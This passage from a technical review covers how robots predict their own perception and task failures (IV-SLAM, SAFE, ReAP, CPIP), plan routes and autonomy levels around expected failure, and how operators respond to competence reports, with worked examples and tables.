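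For depth, the researchers simplified φ to three flat steps. If *e* is the estimated distance minus the true one, α the largest tolerable error and *R* the system's maximum range, the predicted density is

- *p*(false obstacle) / (*R* − α), for *e* between −*R* and −α;
- *p*(correct) / 2α, for *e* between −α and α;
- *p*(missed obstacle) / (*R* − α), for *e* between α and *R*.

A distance estimate that is too short counts as a false obstacle, and one that is too long counts as a missed obstacle. Suppose α is 1 metre, *R* is 10 metres and the probability of a missed obstacle is 0.18. The probability density in the last step is 0.18/9, or 0.02 per metre, so the chance that the obstacle is at least 5 metres closer than estimated is 5 × 0.02, or 10 percent. It is crude to treat 2-metre and 9-metre errors as equally likely, but three steps are easier to learn than a full curve.

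A robot without a better sensor can compare its earlier estimates with later ones instead. Its current estimate of where it was a few seconds ago is usually more accurate than the one it made at the time, because it has since seen the same objects from other angles. The difference between the two is a sample of the error in the earlier estimate. Engineers can also process the recorded images later with a more accurate program that is too slow to run on the robot. The *IVOA* paper describes an earlier method for self-driving cars that compared the objects detected by the left and right cameras and treated disagreements as signs of a missed object.

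### Giving doubtful points less weight

*IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020), partly funded by DARPA, presents a system based on consistency over time. SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping. Visual SLAM picks out distinctive points in a camera image, such as the corner of a window, and finds them again in later images. It then searches for the camera positions and the map that best explain where the points appeared. The reprojection error is the gap between where a mapped point should appear and where the software found it.

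The distribution of these errors varies from point to point, but standard software assumes it is the same for every point. For example, a sharp corner on the robot's own shadow is easy to find again, but it moves with the robot and causes errors in software that treats it as fixed.

IV-SLAM uses a neural network to predict a cost *c* for every pixel, from 0 for a reliable point to 1 for an unreliable one. The software takes fewer points from parts of the image with high costs, and gives the doubtful points that remain less influence. If *x* is a point's squared reprojection error, scaled by its normal spread, the point adds this penalty to the total that the software minimises:

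penalty = *x*, if *x* < δ

penalty = 2√(δ*x*) − δ, if *x* ≥ δ

where δ = 7.82 × (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*)

(The second line is a correction. The published version has δ where √δ belongs, so its two parts do not meet at the threshold.)

Suppose a point lies four times its normal spread from where it should be, so that *x* is 16. If *c* is 0, δ is 7.82 and the penalty is 14.6. If *c* is 0.8, δ is 0.87 and the penalty is 6.6. The doubtful point (*c* = 0.8) also has a third as much influence on the solution as the reliable one (*c* = 0), so the software shifts the robot's estimated position less to fit it.

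The training labels come from reprojection errors in the software's own solution. A laser scanner (lidar) gives a second estimate of the robot's position, and the labeling program discards any image for which the two estimates differ too much. The lidar is only a check, so its estimates can be rough.

Rabiee and Biswas compared IV-SLAM with ORB-SLAM, the established software they had built it on. They used a wheeled robot on a campus, a simulated car in varied weather, and two public collections of recordings, EuRoC from small drones and KITTI from a car.

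| Test | Translation error, IV-SLAM | Translation error, ORB-SLAM | Distance between failures, IV-SLAM | Distance between failures, ORB-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus robot | 5.85% | 9.20% | 621 m | 357 m |
| Simulated car | 12.25% | 18.20% | 450 m | 313 m |
| EuRoC | 4.74% | 5.64% | – | – |
| KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% | – | – |

A failure here means the software lost track of the robot's position. Neither program failed on KITTI, and each failed once on EuRoC, during severe motion blur. Rotation errors fell less than translation errors, from 0.555 to 0.511 degrees per metre on the campus robot and from 0.197 to 0.172 in simulation.

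The method therefore helps in difficult scenes and makes no difference in easy ones. About 70 percent of its average advantage on EuRoC comes from one of the 11 flights, and IV-SLAM did slightly worse on four others. The campus result rests on few failures, because all the recordings together, including those used for training, cover little more than 7 kilometres. The test can have contained only about a dozen failures for IV-SLAM and 20 for ORB-SLAM. The translation errors probably understate the improvement, though, because they cover only the stretches where a program kept track, and ORB-SLAM lost track more often in the hard parts.

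Rejecting unreliable points can also cause tracking to fail. On two of the simulated drives, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM. The car turned fast, few points stayed in view, and IV-SLAM could not find enough of them while avoiding the unreliable ones on the asphalt. ORB-SLAM used the asphalt points and kept tracking, though with large errors.

### Compared with ensembles and dropout

The stereo methods in *IVOA*, like ORB-SLAM, follow hand-written rules. For a learned vision system, engineers can instead estimate uncertainty by measuring how much the results differ across an ensemble of networks, or across several runs of one network with dropout. In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas compared these methods with introspective perception on GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from stereo images. They counted any pixel with a depth error above 1 metre as a failure. They trained all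 the networks in a simulated city, then tested them on new drives there and in a simulated neighbourhood held out from training.

The published precision and recall must be averages over two classes, failed pixels and good ones, because an uncalibrated dropout network that predicted almost no failures still had a recall of 0.50. The last two columns of the table undo this averaging, using the share of failed pixels that the published figures imply, about 2.5 percent in the city and 4.7 percent in the neighbourhood.

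| Place and method | Precision (published) | Recall (published) | Failures caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: introspective perception | 0.63 | 0.87 | 80% | 27% |
| City: ensemble of three | 0.66 | 0.85 | 74% | 34% |
| City: dropout | 0.59 | 0.80 | 67% | 19% |
| Neighbourhood: introspective perception | 0.62 | 0.82 | 74% | 25% |
| Neighbourhood: ensemble of three | 0.67 | 0.83 | 72% | 36% |
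| Neighbourhood: dropout | 0.63 | 0.81 | 72% | 28% |

The ensemble detected failures better overall in both the city and the neighbourhood. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72 in both places, while introspective perception scored 0.69 in the city and 0.65 in the neighbourhood. Introspective perception caught slightly more failures but raised more false alarms. It flagged about 5 percent of good pixels in the city and 11 percent in the neighbourhood, compared with 4 and 6 percent for the ensemble.

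Introspective perception had the best negative log likelihood in both places. This measures how well predicted probabilities fit the results, and lower is better. In the neighbourhood, introspective perception scored −0.806 and the ensemble scored −0.770. But this measure cannot be negative for yes-or-no outcomes, so it is unclear what the size of the difference means.

Introspective perception is faster than the ensemble. The second model took 17 milliseconds per image and used 17 megabytes of memory, while the ensemble took 245 milliseconds and used 222 megabytes. The ensemble's time probably includes all three depth networks, one of which the robot would run anyway. If so, a robot using introspective perception would need about 100 milliseconds in total, two-fifths of the ensemble's time. The ensemble and dropout methods also needed calibration on labeled data. Without it, both missed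 nearly all failures in the neighbourhood.

### Wrong labels and new places

A robot that labels its own vision errors by checking against a second sensor can mislabel them when that sensor is wrong. Suppose the robot checks its stereo cameras against a depth camera. If both miss a glass door, the stereo system's result is labeled "correctly free", and the error-predicting model learns that glass is safe. If only the depth camera misses the door, the stereo system's correct detection is labeled "false obstacle", and the model learns to predict an error where there is none.

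Sunlight is known to interfere with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could use the sensor outdoors only when there was little sun. The training data therefore contained few of the bright scenes in which glare is most likely. Lidar would avoid this problem but costs more.

Consistency over time can fail too. If most of the points in view are on a moving bus, the software may treat the bus as standing still because that fits the images best. Those points would then have small errors and look reliable. IV-SLAM's lidar check discards such images instead of correcting their labels, so the second model never trains on the worst failures. Rabiee and Biswas argue that it can learn from milder cases instead. For example, points on the robot's shadow often cause small errors while enough other points keep the software on track, and these examples teach the model to discount the shadow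 before it fills the view. This argument is convincing for failures that build up from small errors, but the model can't learn this way about failures that have no mild form.

The second model also has no basis for recognising errors unlike those in its training. *IVOA* leaves out uncertain predictions, which gives some protection, but the researchers tested this on the same kinds of ground they had trained on. On one of Daftry and colleagues' flights, the drone's predictor raised an alarm over open ground, which was new to it. The drone carried no source of true depth on that flight, so nobody could check whether the alarm was right.

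In a new place, the vision system and the second model may fail together, as BAE's classifier and its monitor, MindfuL, did on new obstacles. Rabiee and Biswas argue that the second model has an easier task, because it only has to recognise that an image contains too little information. This is true of dark images but less so of unfamiliar objects, which may also be missing from the second model's training data. An ensemble of three such models helped only a little in the neighbourhood. By the same calculation as in the table, it caught 79 percent of failures, up from 74 percent with one model, but only 23 percent of its warnings were right. The neighbourhood was also a mild test, since it came from the same simulator and simulated cameras as the city.

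The proposed remedy is to keep collecting labels wherever the robots work. This requires a source of ground truth in each new place, and at first the robot has to use a predictor trained elsewhere. As with MindfuL, engineers also have to update the predictor after they retrain the vision system.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robots use a single vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, so they have no separate vision system to check. Such models often succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time on tasks from their training but only 30 to 60 percent on new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025). Recent failure detectors therefore predict whether the whole task is going wrong while the robot is working.

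The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that reads the model's last internal layer. It trains on successful and failed runs, labeled only by outcome. *SAFE* sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. As with any conformal guarantee, this limit may not hold for a new task.

On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the detector gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 78 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. Measures based on the robot model's action probabilities did much worse. For the OpenVLA model, the best of these reached 54 percent, close to chance, while *SAFE* reached 73 percent. As in Godwin's tests, the model's internal features contained information about failure that was missing from its action probabilities.

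*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) returned to judging images from outside. One part of its monitor estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images alone. A second part predicts how the robot's next movements will change the first part's internal summary of the scene, so the monitor can raise an alarm before a bad movement begins. In the training labels, the risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one.

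Liu and colleagues scored each monitor on both accuracy and timing:

score = ½ × (average share of a failed run still left at the first alarm + share of successful runs without an alarm)

A missed failure counts as 0 in the first term. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or if it always raises one at the start. A monitor that catches every failure halfway through, with no false alarms, scores 0.75.

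| Robot model and tasks | ReAP | SAFE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.701 | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| π0, simulated | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.751 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.701 | 0.589 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM, simulated | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.545 |
| π0.5, folding cloth | 0.603 | 0.624 | 0.584 |
| π0.5, stacking plates | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.754 |
| π0.5, picking up cubes | 0.718 | 0.572 | 0.668 |

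The monitor's main strength is early warning. If timing is ignored, another method was more accurate in three of the four simulated tests. The planned movements mattered. When the researchers replaced them in the second part's input with movements from a different run of the same task, its score on OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. The monitor added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the robot's own model needed for each decision.

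These results do not settle whether a monitor should use the internal features of the robot's model. For the three tasks on a real robot, Liu and colleagues trained their monitor on earlier runs of the same tasks, whereas *SAFE* was designed for tasks its detector had not been trained on. The answer may also depend on the model. The *SAFE* researchers found that failed runs of one model, π0-FAST, clustered together in its internal features whatever the task, but Liu and colleagues saw little such separation in OpenVLA.

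Most of these detectors need recorded failures, which are scarce. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created more by altering successful movements, then used them to train a model to recognise failures from images and text. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures. It raises an alarm when the robot model's internal features are unlike those from training, or when successive plans for the same few moments are inconsistent. The first signal can cause false alarms, because an unfamiliar scene may still be easy for the robot.

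An alarm is useful only if the robot can act on it. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the monitor recorded alarms without interrupting the robot, so the tests could not show how many failures a timely stop would have prevented. Pacaud and colleagues connected their detector to a robot's control system, and the robot completed more tasks both in simulation and in the real world.

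## Planning routes and autonomy levels around expected failure

A robot that predicts it will fail can stop, take another route, or ask a person to watch or take over for the difficult part. To choose among these options, its planner has to weigh the chance of failure against the time and human attention needed to avoid it.

Researchers usually treat planning around expected failure as a stochastic shortest path problem. In this type of Markov decision process, every action has a cost, such as the time it takes, and the planner looks for the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost. The transition model includes the competence estimate as the probability that an action will fail or that a person will step in.

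### Choosing a level of autonomy

The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues plan the route and how much human help to use together. They assign each action one of four levels of autonomy, from a person doing it to the machine acting without supervision. The fullest account, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), uses the example of a self-driving car stuck behind a parked truck on a narrow road. The car can wait, edge out for a better view or overtake through the oncoming lane, and it must choose a level of autonomy for whichever action it takes.

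The level changes what the planner expects to happen. If the car overtakes under supervision, the probability that it ends up in state *s*′ is

P(*s*′) = P(no override) × *T*(*s*′) + P(override) × *H*(*s*′)

*T* is the car's own transition model, and *H* gives the probability that the driver, after taking over, would bring the car to *s*′. If the car asks for approval first, a refusal leaves it in its present state, *s*:

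P(*s*′) = P(approval) × *T*(*s*′) + P(refusal) × [*s*′ = *s*]

The bracket is 1 if the state is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

The planner also accounts for the burden on the person. One simulation assigned 10 points of burden when the person drove, 2 when they answered a request for approval and 1 when they supervised. An override added another 10, because the person then finished the manoeuvre. If *q* is the probability of an override, supervision averages 1 + 10*q* points, which is less than the 10 for driving as long as *q* is below 0.9. Unsupervised driving scored 0, and the car would have used it everywhere if the person had allowed it.

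At the start *q* is unknown, so the car learns to predict the person's response from past approvals, refusals and overrides. It also begins with a list of permitted levels for each situation, and must ask the person before adding a neighbouring level. If the initial list contains only levels the person would allow, the car will never use a forbidden one.

In this account, the car's competence is the cheapest level for a situation, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds. This is usually the highest level the person allows. Basich and colleagues prove that the car will eventually use the right level in every situation, under these main assumptions:

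- the person's responses to a given situation follow fixed probabilities;
- the car keeps meeting every situation and trying every action in it;
- the car can get from its initial list to the right level one permitted step at a time.

The human supervisor doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. On a simulated map of the area around Amherst, Massachusetts, three simulated supervisors gave the expected response 80, 90 or 100 percent of the time. A fourth began at 60 percent and improved by 10 points per trip. With all four, the car learned the right level of autonomy for every situation it could reach, although the 80 percent supervisor had to respond about twice as often as the others. After 100 trips, the car had also changed its routes and tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, where it would have needed a lot of help because of pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads.

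The car learns poorly if the person responds to something that its model leaves out. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that asks to open closed doors and gets approval half the time. Once it records the size of each door, it finds that the person always approves light doors and never heavy ones. The paper's method looks for situations where the responses seem random, finds the unused feature that best predicts them and adds it to the model. In a simulated campus with random deliveries, a robot with this method came close to using the right level of autonomy everywhere, while one without it improved by only a few percentage points. When every delivery had the same start and destination, the method missed the feature that mattered at crosswalks, because the robot used only one crosswalk.

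Real supervisors are harder to predict. The 2022 paper reports correlations between 11 features and three kinds of override for two safety drivers in a prototype car. The correlation between one feature and the same kind of override was 0.27 for one driver and −0.20 for the other. The paper states that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in either direction, but its table includes one of −0.55. Even that feature would account for only about 30 percent of the variation in the driver's overrides.

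Some overrides may also have little to do with the car's ability, as when a driver takes the wheel because other cars are queuing behind. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy should be a design decision that need not closely follow capability, so designers can make a capable agent consult its user regularly or let a weak one act alone on simple tasks. Competence-aware systems partly allow this, because designers can permanently rule out a level of autonomy, for instance in school zones.

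### Planning around predicted vision errors

Learning from overrides takes time in every new place, and someone has to list the features that might matter. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, used predicted vision errors instead. Their planner, CPIP, came out of the CAML project led by Charles River Analytics. It works as follows:

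1. The robot starts with a map of places joined by edges. Each edge has an expected travel time and a probability of failure, which is the same small number everywhere.
2. As the robot drives, an error-predicting network like the one in *IVOA* flags pieces of the camera image where the stereo system is likely to misjudge depth.
3. Two more networks use only the flagged pieces to predict whether the robot is about to fail. One receives all the pieces in their original positions, and the other receives one piece at a time. CPIP accepts a prediction of failure only if the second network can trace it to at least one piece.
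4. CPIP updates the failure probability of the edge.
5. The planner searches again for the route with the lowest expected cost.

CPIP keeps separate probabilities for two classes of failure. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task. The robot can continue with help after a non-catastrophic failure, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there.

The researchers separated vision errors from task failures because robots rarely fail. A robot with a depth camera can label many vision errors by itself, but it will have few recorded failures to learn from. A network trained on whole images from those few failures might memorise the places where they happened.

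The update in step 4 uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure:

*l*ₜ = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *l*ₜ₋₁ − *l*₀

Here *p* is the failure probability predicted from the latest image, *l*ₜ₋₁ is the previous belief in log odds and *l*₀ is the starting belief. Suppose the starting probability is 0.01, so that *l*₀ is −4.595. If the first image gives a *p* of 0.7, its log odds are 0.847. The new belief is 0.847 − 4.595 + 4.595 = 0.847, which is a probability of 0.70. A second image with the same *p* raises the log odds to 0.847 + 0.847 + 4.595, or about 6.29, and the probability to about 0.998.

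The second image has such a large effect because the rule compares its 0.7 with the starting 0.01, and so multiplies the odds of failure by 231. This is correct only if the images are independent evidence, meaning that once we know whether an edge is dangerous, one image provides no information about the next. Successive images of the same shiny floor break this assumption. If the second image is almost a copy of the first, the belief should stay near 0.70.

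CPIP processes five images a second and averages its predictions over several of them. This reduces random errors, but not an error that all the images share. The paper's notation implies one update per pass along an edge, which would help, but the floor may look the same on the next pass, so the same error could recur.

A robot's estimate of its chance of failure can change its route. Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 100, and recovering from a failure in the corridor takes another 300. If the failure probability is 0.01, the corridor's expected time is 60 + 0.01 × 300 = 63 seconds, so the robot uses it. At 0.70 the expected time is 270 seconds, so the robot takes the detour. The detour is faster on average whenever the probability is above 40/300, or about 13 percent.

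Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each edge and avoids edges where the robot has often failed. They tested both in places that CPIP's networks had not trained on: a small indoor maze, a whole floor of a building and a simulated city.

| Test | Tasks | Completed, CPIP | Completed, counting planner | Failures avoided, CPIP | Failures avoided, counting planner |
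|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

The paper claims that CPIP reduces failures by more than 80 percent. The simulation supports this, with 3 failures for CPIP and 17 for the counting planner, a reduction of 82 percent. CPIP also did better in the real-robot tests, but those tests were small. If the tasks were independent and the planners equally good, chance alone would produce a difference in completion at least this large about one time in five in the maze and one time in ten on the building floor.

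CPIP's advantage also depends on the length of the test, and should shrink the longer both planners work in the same building. The counting planner has to fail on an edge before it can learn to avoid it, so it does worst in a new place.

CPIP's caution added little time. Its average time was between 2 percent shorter and 4 percent longer than that of a planner given the true failure probabilities in advance, counting only tasks that both planners completed.

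When the simulated car drove every edge 50 times, CPIP's networks correctly predicted just over 70 percent of failures. Most mistakes involved hazards that looked very different from those in training. The planner probably did better than its networks because a robot can see the same hazard in many images, and because CPIP also raises an edge's failure probability after an actual failure.

To test whether introspective perception was necessary, the researchers trained a single network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as CPIP in the training city but clearly worse in a new one, which supports predicting vision errors first. However, the single network also lacked CPIP's averaging over time and its check between two networks, so the comparison does not show how much introspective perception contributed on its own.

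### Steering away from unfamiliar parts of the view

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) describes a method for planning a robot's next few seconds of movement, whereas CPIP chooses among the edges of a map. The simulated robot drives on the Moon and uses a classifier trained to recognise kinds of terrain, such as smooth ground and crater edges. In the tests, the robot also meets astronauts, ladders and a habitat, none of which were in the classifier's training images.

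They score each image by the probability that the classifier is right about it:

score = P(correct, if the image is familiar) × P(image is familiar)

The score is the classifier's confidence multiplied by the probability that the image is familiar. To estimate that probability, another network compresses the image and rebuilds it, which works well only for images like those in training. An image with a confidence of 0.95 and a 0.1 probability of being familiar scores 0.095. This is a cautious estimate, because the classifier may also be right about an unfamiliar image.

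The software divides an image into regions and scores each one by hiding it and having a network fill the gap from the surroundings. A region that differs greatly from the network's prediction gets a low score. The planner then generates 128 possible six-second paths and lays them over the scored image. It discards every path that crosses a region scoring below 0.8 and chooses the best of the rest. If none is left, the robot backs up and turns away.

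Pohland and Tomlin compared this planner with simpler ones in five scenarios, with ten trials each. The paper's summary figures for the planners that use regions do not match the averages calculated from its results for each scenario, so the table gives both.

| Scores used | Response to a low score | Reached goal (summary) | Reached goal (average) | Collided (summary) | Collided (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
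| None | – | 62% | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| Whole image | Turn away | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Regions | Turn away | 90% | 84% | 10% | 8% |
| Regions | Discard paths | 88% | 92% | 8% | 16% |
| Both | Turn away | 88% | 76% | 2% | 10% |
| Both | Discard paths | 100% | 92% | 4% | 14% |

A robot could collide and still reach its goal in time, so the same run can count in both columns. By either set of figures, scoring regions greatly reduced collisions and helped the robot reach its goal. It is less clear which response to the scores is best. Discarding paths while using both scores looks close to ideal in the summary, but in the averages, discarding paths gets the robot to its goal more often than turning away does, with more collisions.

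Some collisions happened because the robot had a narrow view and no memory. When it turned away from a ladder, the ladder could leave the image, and the planner no longer accounted for it. CPIP's map provides such a memory, but only for whole edges. Pohland and Tomlin suggest adding a memory of nearby regions.

The planner that scored only whole images avoided collisions mainly by keeping the robot from reaching its destination. It did worst on the drive to the habitat, where the robot never arrived, even though the unfamiliar building posed no danger on this route. When the planner used no scores, the robot reached the habitat in all ten trials without a collision.

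### When avoidance prevents a test

A robot that detours around a corridor it predicts is dangerous cannot find out whether the danger was real, so a false alarm goes uncorrected. It can correct the opposite mistake, because it will enter a corridor it wrongly predicts is safe and fail there. Over time, its remaining errors will tend to be false alarms.

CPIP is vulnerable to this problem. Its paper describes how failures, and images that predict them, change the estimated chance of failure on an edge, but not how a safe pass could lower that estimate. If glare from a low sun causes a false alarm in the morning, the robot may avoid the corridor all day. The researchers could check the predictions in simulation because they had the car drive every edge many times, including the dangerous ones, which an operator would rarely do with a real robot.

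Competence-aware systems have a similar difficulty, because the proof that they find the right level of autonomy assumes they keep trying every action in every situation. A planner that avoids difficult streets breaks this assumption. In a simulation of the parked-truck example, the car never learned the right level for situations it did not visit. Basich and colleagues point out that the car could still perform close to optimally, since it did not need to enter those situations. That answer works as long as nothing changes, but if the city widens a street or engineers improve the car's vision, the old estimate may keep the car away from a route it could now handle.

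Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how sure the robot is and how often it will use the result. Suppose the corridor in the earlier example either always causes a failure or never does, so that one pass settles the question. At a failure probability of 0.70, trying the corridor takes an average of 170 seconds longer than the detour. There is a 30 percent chance that the corridor is safe, which would save 40 seconds on each later trip, so the average saving is 12 seconds per trip. The test makes up the lost time after 15 trips. At a failure probability of 0.998, it would take about 3,500 trips. Treating two nearly identical images as independent evidence therefore practically rules out ever testing the corridor, even though it does not change the robot's route today.

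This calculation does not apply to a staircase, where a failed test could destroy the robot. Pohland and Tomlin call for robots to explore unfamiliar regions cautiously instead of always avoiding them, but leave the method to future work. Competence-aware systems already have one safe way to explore, which is to have the car drive a street it may not handle well while a person watches, though this uses the person's time.

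A robot can also test how it moves before committing to a route. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), a damaged robot makes two fairly low-risk trial movements before it chooses among three routes or declines to go. One version of its model predicts the chance of success and the travel time on each kind of terrain, then multiplies the chances along each route and adds the times. A route counts as feasible if its chance of success is at least 70 percent. A route with three stretches at 90 percent each would qualify, with an overall chance of 73 percent, but a fourth such stretch would lower that to 66 percent and rule the route out. Multiplying the chances may be misleading if the same damage causes failures on every stretch.

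A robot can also attempt the risky step but watch it more closely. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) describes an assembly robot whose planner uses failure rates from past runs. The planner can add a camera check only before steps that often fail, or choose a less worn brick. For now, people make these changes to the plan by hand. Unlike a detour, an extra check still produces a record of whether the step worked.

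Better recovery also reduces the time lost when a robot tests a prediction of failure. *InFeR* (2025) presents navigation software that detects failures as they happen, such as a pedestrian blocking the way, and tries to recover from them. If recovering from a failure in the corridor took 30 seconds instead of 300, the robot would use the corridor even at a failure probability of 0.998, because the expected time would be about 90 seconds, compared with 100 for the detour. It would then learn on its first trip whether the prediction was right.

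## What operators do with a machine's competence report

A robot that asks for help on a difficult street still depends on the person who gets the request, who may take over too late, take over needlessly or ignore the robot. Norton and colleagues therefore treat how a robot communicates its proficiency and how a person understands it as separate stages, with separate measures. DARPA evaluated only the accuracy of the machine's statements, but researchers at Colorado and SRI ran experiments with people.

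### Numbers, labels, sentences and recommendations

An operator may have only seconds to read a full statement of conditions, strategy and expected performance, so designers often shorten it. Suppose a delivery robot is likely to slip on a wet ramp. It could report this in several ways:

| Form | Example | What the operator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "5% chance of arriving within 10 minutes" | What the problem is |
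| Verbal label | "Arrival within 10 minutes is highly unlikely" | What the problem is, and how unlikely arrival is |
| Sentence naming the condition | "The ramp is wet and the robot will probably slip" | How likely the robot is to arrive anyway |
| Recommended action | "Drive the ramp by hand" | Whether the advice suits the operator's own priorities |

A label such as "highly unlikely" is quick to read, but one operator may take it to mean 2 percent and another 15 percent. A sentence that names the condition lets the operator deal with the cause, for example by waiting for a wet ramp to dry.

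A recommendation is the easiest form of report to act on, but it depends on the penalties for failing and for calling off the task, which the machine may not have. If a trip has a 40 percent chance of failure and the penalty for failure is 5 points, the expected loss is 2 points. Calling the trip off then makes sense if the penalty for doing so is 1 point, but not if it is 3.

The Colorado researchers put one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", into a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." No condition is given in these sentences, so an operator can't tell whether the problem is debris or distance. "Bad confidence" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the robot expects to fail or that its forecasts are poor.

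### MindfuL's two interfaces

BAE combined several of these forms in MindfuL, which has two interfaces, according to Avionics International. The live interface gives the operator full competency statements and may recommend an action, such as taking manual control.

In the other interface, people review data from past experiences and label them. The labels make later statements more accurate and replace names such as "topic 9" with words that an operator can use. But a poor label can confuse operators in every statement that uses it. An operator on a gravel road, for example, would be puzzled by a warning about a "volcano", one of the labels in Allen's tests. Reviewers presumably also need some of the original images, which MindfuL's compressed records do not contain.

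Julia Filiberti, a scientist at BAE, told Avionics International that alerts about unfamiliar surroundings "increase transparency and build trust". But such an alert should make an operator rely on the machine less at that moment, and it can do that while building trust only if trust and reliance are different.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

These experiments measure trust by asking people about a machine in a questionnaire, whereas people show reliance by letting the machine act. Appropriate reliance means relying on the machine when it will succeed and not when it will fail. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the term similarly to advice, where people should accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

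An operator can rely on a robot at the right overall rate but for the wrong tasks. Suppose a robot would succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. An operator who always relies on it makes the right choice 70 times. An operator who matches the robot's success rate by relying on it for 70 tasks picked at random makes the right choice only about 58 times, allowing 49 successes and avoiding 9 failures. A competence report is useful if it helps the operator distinguish the tasks the robot would complete from those it would fail.

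DARPA's premise was that people who know a machine's competence will trust it in a useful way. If that is right, accurate reports should increase appropriate reliance, but not necessarily stated trust, since an accurate report from a poor robot should lower it. Nick Conlon, who led several of the Colorado studies, said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) that people may drive a robot off a cliff if they trust it too much, or let it "collect dust in a corner" if they trust it too little.

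### Two online experiments

Israelsen and colleagues summarise an early experiment in which 255 people, recruited online, supervised the doughnut truck. For each delivery, they saw a map and decided whether to send the truck or cancel. Some also saw reports on the likely outcome, the quality of the truck's planner, or both. They earned money for each successful delivery, lost a lot if the truck was captured and lost a little if they cancelled.

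The group that saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck. The researchers see the small size of the increase in trust as a good sign, because the deliveries were difficult and people's expectations seemed to match what the truck could do. That is plausible, but the increase would also be small if the reports hardly affected how people felt about the truck.

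*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* gave people more control. Its 155 online participants each guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, switching at any time, and they could also abort the task. Debris knocked the robot off course only when it was driving itself, but a crater ended the task in either mode. Participants saw only the obstacles near the robot and those it had already passed.

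Each task began with 5 bonus points. A failure deducted 5 points, an abort deducted 3 and every manual move deducted 0.1, so driving 30 squares by hand lost as many points as aborting.

The researchers varied two things between participants:

- the reports: some robots gave a label computed from simulated runs, and others gave a label picked at random;
- the driving: some robots followed a good policy, and others followed it only half the time and otherwise moved at random.

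Every participant also did a set of tasks without reports. Nobody knew which kind of robot they had.

Participants had significantly fewer failures with computed reports than with none. They also aborted more often, perhaps because they could tell from a low label that the task was hard. The statistical test covered successes, failures and aborts together, so it does not show how many of the avoided failures became successes and how many became aborts. The paper calls the effect moderate, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). But the published test result and number of tasks imply about 0.15, which is usually considered small. The quality of the robot's driving had a much larger effect, at 0.35.

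To measure reliance, the researchers compared the moves made by the robot and by the participant:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The score is the robot's moves minus the participant's, divided by the total, so 24 robot moves and 6 participant moves give 18/30, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the robot did all the driving, and −1 means the participant did. Participants drove much more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good", though some still let the robot drive after a poor report.

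However, participants also tended to follow the labels when these were random, though they had only about four tasks in which to notice that the reports were worthless. The reports clearly changed reliance, but this alone does not show that they made it more appropriate. Any report, even a random one, might have made people more careful. Comparing failures under computed and random reports would have been a better test. The researchers collected the data for this comparison but left the random reports out of their analysis of failures and trust.

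The computed reports also seem to have been too optimistic for some robots. As the paper describes the method, the simulations used the good policy even when the robot would move at random half the time. The experiment may therefore have underestimated the benefit of accurate reports.

Participants' stated trust in the robot's capability and reliability rose only slightly with computed reports, and neither increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). Good driving raised both by about one standard deviation. The researchers suggest that participants based their questionnaire answers on the robot's driving rather than its reports. Participants also filled in the questionnaire once per set of tasks, so if reports raised trust on easy tasks and lowered it on hard ones, the effects could have cancelled out.

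A second paper from the same year, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), found more positive results. In an online navigation task, reports helped people recognise when to rely on a robot, and led to better performance and more trust. According to Israelsen and colleagues, this study also compared computed reports with random ones. The two papers have the same authors and very similar designs, so they may not be independent evidence.

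### Reports from real robots

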